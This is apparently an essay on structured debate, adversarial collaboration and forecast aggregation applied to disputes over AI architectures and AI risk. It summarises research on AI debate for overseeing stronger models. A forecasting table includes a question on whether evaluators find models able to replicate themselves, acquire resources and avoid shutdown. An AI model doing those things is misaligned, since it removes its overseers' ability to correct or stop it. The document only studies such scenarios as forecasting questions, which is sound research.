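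McCarthy, one of AI's best-informed defenders, was right about its future but much less reliable about how the field would get there. His written reply to the report, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, mentions a £250 bet he had made that chess programs would get well past amateur level by 1978. He lost it to David Levy, a chess master whom Lighthill had consulted. McCarthy also thought that master-level chess would take more than better search, and would need programs that could recognise the patterns human players call chess ideas. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of positions, although later programs did learn such patterns with neural networks. McCarthy also listed sequence extrapolation among the approaches that researchers had "explored and tentatively rejected". Language models, which learn by predicting the next token in a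 sequence, are at least distantly related to that approach.

### The Pathway debate

On 5 May 2026 Pathway, a start-up that wants to replace the Transformer, staged a debate in San Francisco as a mock boxing match. Its event page, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), advertised "punchy rounds", team signs and a charity prize for the winners. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the Transformer's inventors, defended it against Adrian Kosowski of Pathway, Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Llion Jones of Sakana AI, a fellow inventor who, according to the page, had "switched sides". All three challengers hold senior posts at companies developing alternatives. A "clapometer" measured the applause, and the Transformer won.

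Pathway had a stake in the result. Kosowski invented Dragon Hatchling, the company's rival to the Transformer, and one of the two moderators was Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive and a co-author of that design. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, co-sponsored the event. The registration page for Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* cited a newspaper's prediction that post-Transformer models would dominate AI in 2026 and added, "We're making that prediction a reality". Guests needed the host's approval to attend.

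The host's side lost, so the host's bias can't explain the verdict. But applause is poor evidence about the technology. A clapometer measures applause from listeners who arrived convinced as well as from those who changed their minds, and people clap for good jokes as readily as for good arguments. Many public debates deal with the first problem by polling the audience before and after, but a ten-point swing still shows only that one side was more persuasive.

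More usefully, Kaiser said he would concede if shown a better scaling curve, ideally on a private test set. A scaling curve shows how a model's error falls as its developers use more computing power to train it. A private test set prevents anyone from training a model on the answers or repeatedly adjusting it until the score improves.

Kaiser asked for a curve because a single result can favour the wrong design. Let *C* be the computing power of a training run, as a multiple of some small run, and suppose that the errors of the Transformer and a rival follow

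$$E_T = C^{-0.05}, \qquad E_R = 1.05\,C^{-0.06}$$

The rival's error is 5% higher in the small run but falls faster, and the two are equal when *C* = 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 130. A comparison at ten times the scale of the small run would therefore favor the Transformer, while one at a thousand times would favor the rival. These figures are invented. If the rival's exponent is actually 0.055, it doesn't catch up until *C* reaches about 17,000, so a small error in measuring the slope can move the crossover beyond any feasible run.

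Kaiser's condition therefore needs more detail before anyone could hold him to it. The two sides would have to agree on how large the runs should be, how large a lead is needed, who keeps the test set, and whether a hybrid counts as a rival. If they also set a deadline, the whole audience could forecast the outcome. It would also be fair to ask Kosowski, Lechner and Jones what result would make them give up.

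### Whether hearing both sides improves judgement

Management researchers have tested two ways of building opposition into group decision-making. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate both plans. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared these methods with ordinary consensus-seeking among management students working on a business case. Both methods produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was the best at bringing out assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier and more willing to accept their decisions.

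A meta-analysis by Schwenk (1990), *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found more support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's plan that nobody had criticised. Much of this research was based on graded written answers to invented cases. The results are decent evidence that opposition leads to better-argued plans, but they offer little help in judging whether a 30% forecast should have been 20%.

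The opposition may also need to be sincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people came up with more and better solutions when they faced someone who really disagreed than someone playing devil's advocate. In a debate about AI architectures, an organiser can invite a real opponent. This is harder when all the members of a panel like the same approach, and a role-player may then be better than no opponent.

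AI safety researchers have studied debate for a different reason, which is to help people supervise models that know more than they do. They hope that two models arguing against each other will expose each other's errors. Their experiments have the advantage of using questions with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story. The models could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help.

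*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on more kinds of question, including mathematics and programming, with models as judges. Debate did better than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on other questions were mixed. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the percentages are out of date, but the finding that judges gained most when the debate passed on information is still informative.

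More recently, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a real controversy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asking people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers improved their accuracy by 10% more than advice from a single adviser did. The gain was 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among sceptics, who had the most to correct. Debate might also help less when the audience is made up of committed proponents of a research approach.

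Debaters may also become worse judges of their own case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen had language models debate policy questions and privately estimate their chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% at the start to 83% by the last round, although the two sides' chances can't total more than 100%. People may behave differently, but it would be unwise to treat the probability an advocate gives straight after a debate as their considered view.

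### Questions that nobody can answer yet

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the story contained the decisive evidence, so the honest debater could quote it and the dishonest one had to explain it away. Advocates debating whether recurrence will beat attention in 2030 have no decisive evidence to quote. They may both be sincere and both be wrong, and the winning design may be one that neither has thought of.

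Mazur ended every trial in this same situation, with only the claims that had no data left to settle. The experiments on AI debate mostly test whether a judge can extract knowledge that the debaters already have. Their results should carry over to parts of a dispute about research approaches, such as whether a published comparison was fair or whether a design runs efficiently on existing chips. They give much less reason to expect that debate will produce accurate forecasts of experiments nobody has run.

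Accuracy also means something different here than on a reading question, where it just means picking the right answer. A judge who goes from 30% to 90% confidence in a new design after a brilliant speech hasn't necessarily improved, even if the design later succeeds, because the evidence may have justified only 40%. A skilled advocate can cause such a jump by describing in vivid detail how an approach will succeed, which makes it easy to forget the other possibilities.

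### A debate that ends in forecasts

An organiser can keep what worked in these cases without asking anyone to pick a winner. The process starts with Mazur's exchange of letters. Each side writes down perhaps five factual claims, the other side marks those that are vague or untestable, and a referee sends them back for revision until both accept the wording. The referee then circulates the points of agreement and the remaining disputes. Next, both sides write forecasting questions about the disputes, with deadlines and rules for settling them. Kaiser's scaling curve would be the subject of one question, and at least a few questions should be settled within a year.

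Before the debate, the judges read this file and privately give a probability for each question. They should come from neighbouring fields, as Kantrowitz wanted, and have no financial stake in either approach. A larger audience can give forecasts too, but it does not choose a winner by applause. The advocates spend most of the debate cross-examining each other on the written claims, and each has to say what result would change their mind. Afterwards, preferably a few days later, the judges and advocates privately give their probabilities again, each with a sentence on what changed their estimates.

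The organiser can test whether the live debate was worth holding by randomly assigning half the audience to read the file and skip the debate. Suppose that the readers' average forecast for a question is 30% and the listeners' is 45%. If the predicted event doesn't happen, the Brier scores of these averages are 0.09 and 0.2025, so the debate made the forecast worse. If it does happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.3025, so the debate improved it. One question is too few to judge by, but thirty or forty, drawn from several debates with different speakers, would begin to show whether cross-examination gives people useful information that the written claims didn't.

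## Adversarial collaboration: finding what would change each side's mind

Opponents in an adversarial collaboration try to work out what would change their own minds, whereas debaters try to change an audience's. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. No test can yet show which AI design will lead in 2030, so opponents who disagree about a forecast look for an earlier event that would be evidence for or against it.

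Participants start by privately giving a probability for the main question. Both sides then propose cruxes. For each crux, everyone estimates the chance that the answer is yes, and the probability they would give for the main question after a yes and after a no. Finally, they agree on a deadline, a rule for settling the crux and somebody to apply it. Kaiser promised to concede if shown a better scaling curve, but he didn't say how likely he was to see one.

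### A worked example

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a new recurrent design will beat Transformers on a named set of tests by the end of 2030. Its proponent says 80% and a critic says 20%. They choose as their crux whether a 30-billion-parameter version of the design will match a Transformer of the same size by the end of 2027.

| | Proponent | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the design passes the comparison | 90% | 25% |
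| Chance of success by 2030 if it passes | 85% | 50% |
| Chance of success by 2030 if it fails | 35% | 10% |

The organiser first checks that these answers agree with the original forecasts:

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.35 = 0.80, \qquad 0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.20$$

The two researchers' estimates are now 60 percentage points apart. The gap will fall to 35 points if the design passes (85% against 50%) and to 25 if it fails (35% against 10%).

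Settling the crux would still leave a large disagreement. If the critic accepted the proponent's 90% for the comparison and changed nothing else, the critic's forecast would rise from 20% to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46%. So a little under half of the 60-point gap comes from disagreement about how the comparison will turn out, and the rest comes from disagreement about what the result would mean. The critic may think, for instance, that laboratories won't rewrite their software for a new design even if it works. If so, the pair need a second crux about adoption.

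Each researcher also expects the other's probability to change more than their own. The proponent expects the critic to end up at 46% on average, and the critic expects the proponent to end up at 47.5%. Neither expects their own probability to change on average, because if they did, they would have a reason to change it now. Both therefore have something to gain from the test if they are sincere. If a proponent claims to be 90% sure of passing but won't agree to a cheap comparison, that is some evidence that they aren't really 90% sure.

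### Measuring the value of a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, used two measures to rank cruxes in a 2023 project on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe them in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The *value of information* is how far one person expects the answer to move their forecast. Let *p* be the person's present probability on the main question, *c* the chance they give to a yes on the crux, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ their probabilities after a yes and a no. Then

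$$\text{VOI} = c\,K(p_1, p) + (1-c)\,K(p_0, p), \qquad K(a,b) = a\log_{10}\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_{10}\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

*K* is zero if the forecast doesn't change and grows the further the forecast moves. The main question itself has the highest possible value, because its answer would move the forecast to 0% or 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also give each crux's value as a percentage of that maximum. In the worked example, the crux has 11% of the maximum value for the proponent and 17% for the critic.

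Dividing by the maximum makes a large difference for people with very low forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But *K* is nearly nine times larger for the second move. The first move counts for more, by a factor of about six, only after the division.

The *value of discrimination* is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. It measures the disagreement between forecasts *p* and *q* as

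$$D(p,q) = (p-q)\left[\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_{10}\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

and subtracts the disagreement they should expect afterwards:

$$\text{VOD} = D(p,q) - \big[\bar c\,D(p_1,q_1) + (1-\bar c)\,D(p_0,q_0)\big]$$

Here *c̄* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The proponent's odds of 9 to 1 and the critic's odds of 1 to 3 give a compromise of √3 to 1, or 63%. On this measure the comparison would remove 68% of their disagreement. The value is negative when the answer would probably increase two people's disagreement.

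### The 2023 project on AI catastrophe

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament on threats to humanity had barely moved specialists or superforecasters towards each other. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with the arguments, and the institute designed the 2023 project partly to test this.

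The adversarial collaboration recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

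The project ran for eight weeks in April and May. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four.

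The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

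The table gives some of the questions about events before 2030, with each group's median answers. The institute calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row may not form one consistent forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk after yes / no | Sceptics' risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.1% |
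| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

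The first question, which named the evaluation group METR, was the best crux for bringing the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its value for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, and one of its two versions ranked first for 49 of them. In the median pair, the sceptic was at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. A yes would move the sceptic to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, widening their gap from 22.7 points to 30.3. A no would move them to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing it to 19.2. Since they jointly gave a yes a 22% chance, the crux should remove about 5% of their disagreement on average. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this into 1.2 percentage points, though weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives about 1.0.

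Almost all of that expected convergence comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing and the concerned participant becomes slightly less worried. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but the sceptics thought one very unlikely.

The question about alignment researchers would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. The concerned participants would be much less worried if researchers they respected became less worried, and somewhat more worried if those researchers did not. The answer would make no difference to the median sceptic. Because the answer is more likely to be no, the expected disagreement in the median pair grows by 10%.

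People can also disagree sharply about an event that is a poor crux. The concerned group's median chance of "transformative" economic growth, defined as world output rising by more than 15% in some year before 2070, was 43%, while the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. But when the institute asked what such growth would imply, ten of the 22 said that it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight that it would lower it and four that it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI and others as a sign that people had powerful AI under control. Before an organiser spends a day on the wording of a crux, it helps to ask both sides in which direction a yes would change their views.

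### Why the groups barely moved

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the other group's own. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

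The date of 2030 mattered more. The catastrophe could still happen in the seventy years after it, so even a surprising answer might reveal little about the risk by 2100. Arithmetic also limited how far the sceptics could expect their forecasts to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%.

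The institute suggests that a single question is unlikely to resolve much of a large disagreement, because if such a question existed, people would already disagree less. This is doubtful as a general rule. The two researchers in the worked example are 60 points apart, yet they have a very good crux because they disagree about an event that would change both their minds. The institute's participants had trouble finding such an event, which may be due to their subject.

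Over a longer period the groups were much closer. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about timing. Proponents of rival AI designs might discover something similar if an organiser asked them about three deadlines instead of one.

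The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would take a long series of unlikely steps. The concerned participants thought that past rates were a poor guide to something this new, and that it was survival that would take a long series of steps. Another commenter on the institute's summary argued that the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with all of history. A third replied that this didn't make the theory more reliable, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. That is a fair point about the argument's strength, but those records come mostly from questions that settled within two years.

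*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical prior beliefs must agree once their probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of stalemate, because the participants plainly started from different priors. They also didn't treat each other's judgement as good evidence, since the question each group found most informative about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

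### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

The 5% figure depends on people predicting their own reactions correctly, and the project gives reasons to doubt that they can. The concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts. Yet some of them lowered those forecasts substantially within weeks because policymakers had started paying attention. If people underestimate how much events will change their forecasts, the 5% figure understates how useful the cruxes are.

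Some answers also changed with the time people spent on them. One question asked about two separate incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if such incidents occurred. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, lower than the group's initial estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

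The institute asked for the probability after a yes but worked out the one after a no from the other answers:

$$p_0 = \frac{p - c\,p_1}{1-c}$$

This saves time, but errors in the other three numbers all carry over into *p*₀, the forecast for the main question if the crux resolves no. For example, if someone gives the main question 20%, the crux 50%, and the main question 60% if the crux resolves yes, *p*₀ would have to be −20%. The institute dropped thirteen inconsistent answers, about 2% of the total. An organiser with fewer questions should ask for both conditional probabilities and let people fix the contradictions themselves.

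People may also picture different things when they imagine a crux question resolving yes. Participants who expected dangerous AI could imagine a model resisting a powerful government, while those who didn't could imagine one that barely met the criteria. One sceptic objected that the abilities in the METR question might exist only in a very weak form. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong complained that one criterion was much harder than the others because meeting it would take a team of human engineers. In the worked example, the proponent could likewise picture the new design winning easily while the critic pictures a tie. They could avoid this by splitting the crux into a clear win, a near tie and a clear loss, with a forecast for each.

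### What carries over to research approaches

The project was about catastrophic risk. Nobody has run one of this size on whether attention or recurrence will win, but some of the obstacles should be smaller for that question. The main question can have a deadline of a few years, and a laboratory can run a matched comparison within months. Proponents and critics are also less likely to start at 25% and 0.1%, so both have more room to move. However, the institute chose participants partly for being collaborative and hid their names in its report. A start-up founder who tells investors that an approach will succeed can't easily give it a 40% chance in public, so an organiser should offer anonymity too.

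The institute has also studied how to find good cruxes. For its conditional trees project, researchers interviewed AI experts to identify the events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and arranged them in a tree of conditional probabilities. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. On average, the interview-based questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites (p = 0.025).

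Only eight forecasters took part, and the comparison set a low bar, because people who write popular forecasting questions seldom choose them for what they reveal about extinction. Nine times a very small value can still be small. But the result fits the 2023 project, in which questions about familiar subjects, such as economic growth and compulsory testing of models, had no value to the median member of either group. It suggests that an organiser comparing AI designs should ask each design's proponents what would change their minds before borrowing questions from a forecasting site.

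### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports an experiment in which the Cogitate Consortium used adversarial collaboration to test two leading theories of how brain activity gives rise to experience. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in a network at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Before collecting the data, proponents of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the design, the predictions and what each result would mean.

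The consortium showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image, but the consortium did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex both when the image appeared and when it disappeared, but the second burst was mostly missing. The results supported other predictions of both theories. Neither camp gave up its theory, and after the first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

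Such an ending is fairly typical. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Several in the last group said they had learned when each side's idea holds. This kind of result would be useful for AI designs, since a funder may learn more from hearing that recurrence works better on long documents and attention on exact recall than that one of them is better overall.

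A failed prediction may not settle much, partly because the test had to suit every side. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from INTREPID, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, explains that every theory needs a prediction for each experiment. If a theory doesn't directly address the experiment, its proponents have to add assumptions to derive a prediction, and they then have little confidence in it. The search for common ground can also lead to tests of something peripheral. In AI, supporters of attention and recurrence could readily agree to compare their designs on short questions. But the case for recurrence rests largely on the computing resources needed for long inputs, so its supporters could lose that comparison without giving up much of their position.

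### Agreeing on the strength of the evidence

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating scientific progress through Bayesian adversarial collaboration*, proposed that opponents state their prior beliefs and turn their theories into models that assign probabilities to the possible results. They can then use a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the result is under one theory than under the other. The update is a multiplication:

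$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{odds before it}$$

In the worked example, this shows a disagreement that is hard to see in the percentages. If the design passes, the critic's odds of success rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1, a Bayes factor of 4. The proponent's odds rise only from 4 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1, a factor of 1.4. The proponent thinks the design would probably pass even if it was going to lose in the end, and so treats a pass as weak evidence. The two could now argue about whether that is right, which is a narrower and more technical question than whether recurrence is the future.

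Suppose they settle on a factor of 4. A pass then takes the critic to 50% and the proponent to 94%, which still leaves a gap of 44 points. The proponent's odds will remain sixteen times the critic's whatever happens, because every result multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. But three favourable results of this strength, each adding new information, would put the critic at 94% and the proponent at 99.6%, a difference that would hardly matter to a funder. The medians in the institute's project started a factor of 333 apart in odds, so an event would need a Bayes factor of that size just to bring the median sceptic to where the median concerned participant began.

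A Bayes factor also discourages vague predictions, because a theory that gives a result only slightly better than even odds gains little support when that result occurs. But proponents of AI designs seldom have a model that gives a probability for a benchmark score. They would have to estimate the probabilities by judgement, and they could disagree about those too.

### From a single crux to a map

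A dispute usually has several cruxes that depend on one another. The institute asked about each question separately, so it can't tell how anyone would react to three surprising answers at once. If two cruxes would each close 5% of a gap, the pair might close 10%, or hardly more than 5% if they tend to come true together.

In *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR)* (2022), Clarke, Cottier and colleagues tried to map the whole structure of disagreements about AI safety. They started from an earlier diagram, reviewed the literature and spoke to experts, then built a software model in which each box is a disputed claim and the arrows show which claims depend on which others. The model covers the possible technical routes to human-level AI, how quickly AI might improve after that, whether safety research would help, and how people could lose control. A user can enter probabilities and see how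 the conclusion changes.

For a dispute about research approaches, a map of this kind would help people find out that they agree on nine boxes out of ten. It also adds steps where people can make mistakes. If a conclusion requires five steps and somebody overstates the probability of each by a tenth, the product is about 60% too high. Someone who distrusts multi-step arguments as much as the institute's sceptics did may not accept the result, however carefully the organiser collects the inputs.

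### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They differed mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

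Erdil named this number in his first answer, giving 10–20% for himself and more than 50% for Kokotajlo. Because they already knew where they differed, they started from the crux. Erdil traced the difference to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving AI research with a fixed stock of computers and data, until perhaps ten years of progress happened in six months. Kokotajlo replied that AI would probably automate AI research completely, with slightly better than even odds of this happening in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. They also disagreed about how AIs much more capable than humans would treat people, and how much evidence the good behaviour of current models provides about that.

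Nobody could yet score the two probabilities as forecasts. In the conversation, Erdil spoke of "the next three years", which run to November 2029, but the deadline in Patel's summary is "before 2029", eleven months earlier. Nobody said, also, who would decide whether an AI was more competent than every human expert.

Erdil's views have probably changed more between conversations than during this one. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opens with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. AGI and full automation may not mean quite the same thing, but full automation sounds at least as demanding, so the change is probably real. Events seem to have changed his forecast more than argument did, as was the case for the concerned participants who changed theirs in 2023.

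Conditional forecasts would show which events might change Erdil's mind again. Suppose an explosion can happen only after AI fully automates AI research. Erdil's 20% could then be the product of a 60% chance that AI does this in time and a 33% chance that an explosion follows, or of 25% and 80%. Both pairs are invented for illustration. If news came in 2027 that a laboratory had automated its research, Erdil would move to about 33% in the first case and would still disagree with Kokotajlo. In the second case he would move to 80%, and they would nearly agree. Erdil's emphasis on the feedback loop suggests the first case, but Patel could have found out by asking each guest for both probabilities.

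## Combining forecasts that disagree

Once the experts have given their final probabilities, a funder usually wants a single number. A SHELF group negotiates one and an IDEA organiser takes an average, but different kinds of average can give very different results when the experts disagree. Suppose five experts give a new design a 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 80% chance of beating the Transformer by 2030. The mean is about 31%, while the median is 10%.

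| Rule | How it works | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 31% |
| Median | Take the middle probability | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn the probabilities into odds, multiply them, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability | 19% |

For *n* experts, the third rule is

$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}$$

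which amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. If backing the design costs $10 million and success would be worth $50 million, the funder should pay at any probability above 20%. The mean is above that threshold, and the median and the geometric mean are below it.

### What each rule assumes

The 2021 LessWrong forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case in which taking the mean makes sense. One expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the others add nothing, and their answers don't reveal who the good one is. Each of the five experts then has a one-in-five chance of being the one to trust, so the combined probability is the mean.

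The geometric mean treats extreme odds as a sign of strong evidence. If the expert at 2% had said 0.01%, the mean would have fallen only from 31.4% to 31.0%, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 19% to 7.5%. The larger drop is useful if the expert has found a fatal flaw in the design, but harmful if they are just stubborn. A single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%.

The median depends only on the middle forecast, so outliers can't distort it, but it is unstable when a panel splits into two groups. If an expert who forecasts 70% replaces the one who forecasts 10%, the median rises from 10% to 60%, while the mean rises to 43% and the geometric mean to 30%.

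*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) recommends the geometric mean as the default, partly because it had beaten the mean and the median in the two large comparisons Sevilla knew of. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the organiser combines the forecasts before or after the experts update on new evidence. For example, if a new experiment multiplies every expert's odds by 4, the geometric mean is 48% in either order, while the mean is 65% if the organiser combines first and 47% if the experts update first. A defender of the mean could reply that the experiment should also give more weight to the optimists, who found the result less surprising, and that with the right adjustment the mean is 65% in either order.

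The geometric mean of odds has a more practical problem when several designs compete. Its forecasts may not add up to 100%, whereas ordinary means always do. In the LessWrong post's example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. An organiser could rescale the numbers to 100%, but then the forecast for one design would depend on whether anyone had asked about its rivals.

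One commenter on the post simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop following it at different times. Averaging the log odds worked better in this simulation because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more of the news. So the best rule depends on why the experts disagree, which an organiser can find out by asking for their reasons.

### Two camps behind one number

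None of the five experts believes anything close to 31%. Three of them average about 6% and the other two average 70%. They may disagree about a single crux, such as whether the design will keep its advantage in large models. If *w* is the probability that it will, and the two camps are right about what follows, the overall chance of success is

$$P = 0.70\,w + 0.057\,(1-w)$$

The mean sets *w* at 40% only because two of the five panel members are optimists. If the organiser had recruited four sceptics for every optimist, *w* would be 20% and the combined forecast would be about 19%. Sevilla recommends the mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one that forecasts when transformative AI will arrive if it comes from Transformer-like methods and another that assumes it comes from brain emulation. But each model's weight should be the probability that its assumption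 is true, and the number of people who hold the assumption is only a rough guide to that probability.

If a test could show which camp is right before most of the money is spent, a funder needs to see both camps' forecasts, because the combined figure of 31% gives no reason to look for such a test. Backing the design immediately has an expected profit of 0.314 × $50 million − $10 million, or $5.7 million. If a cheap experiment could settle the crux first, the funder would pay for the design only after good news. There is a 40% chance of good news, which would raise the expected profit to $25 million, so the expected profit before paying for the experiment is 0.4 × $25 million, or $10 million. The experiment is therefore worth up to $4.3 million.

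Sevilla suggests reporting the number of forecasts and their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. With only five experts, the organiser can list all five forecasts and the main reason for each.

### Extremising

*Extremising* pushes a combined forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

$$o_{\text{new}} = o^{\,a}$$

Extremising helps when experts hold different evidence. Suppose two experts each give a design a 50% chance of success, and each then sees a different experiment whose result is three times as likely if the design is going to fail. Each moves to 25%, so their average is also 25%. But someone who saw both results would multiply the two factors of 3 and put the odds at 9 to 1 against, or a 10% chance of success. Extremising with *a* = 2 gives the same answer. If both experts read about the same experiment, however, the right answer is still 25%, and extremising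 counts the evidence twice.

The starting point matters too. In another example from the LessWrong post, two experts start at 10% and independent evidence moves each of them up to 25%. Their combined evidence justifies 50%, but the formula above would push the forecast down. A more general version pushes it away from the odds *o*₀ that the experts had before seeing their evidence:

$$\log o_{\text{new}} = \log o_0 + a\,(\log o - \log o_0)$$

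For the five experts, *a* = 2.5 gives 3% if they started at 50%, and 42% if they started at 10%. An organiser who doesn't know where they started therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the combined forecast.

Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that extremising improved combined forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. Sevilla's post suggests considering it when a group's past combined forecasts were underconfident, and choosing an exponent that would have worked well on those forecasts. By the end of 2021, however, Sevilla tentatively recommended extremising by default, with an exponent that approaches about 1.7 in large groups. That exponent comes from a theoretical result that assumes each extra forecast adds less new information than the one before. Panels on AI research approaches rarely have a forecasting record for testing whether this default suits them, and the NeurIPS authors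 and trial leaders were overconfident about their own work.

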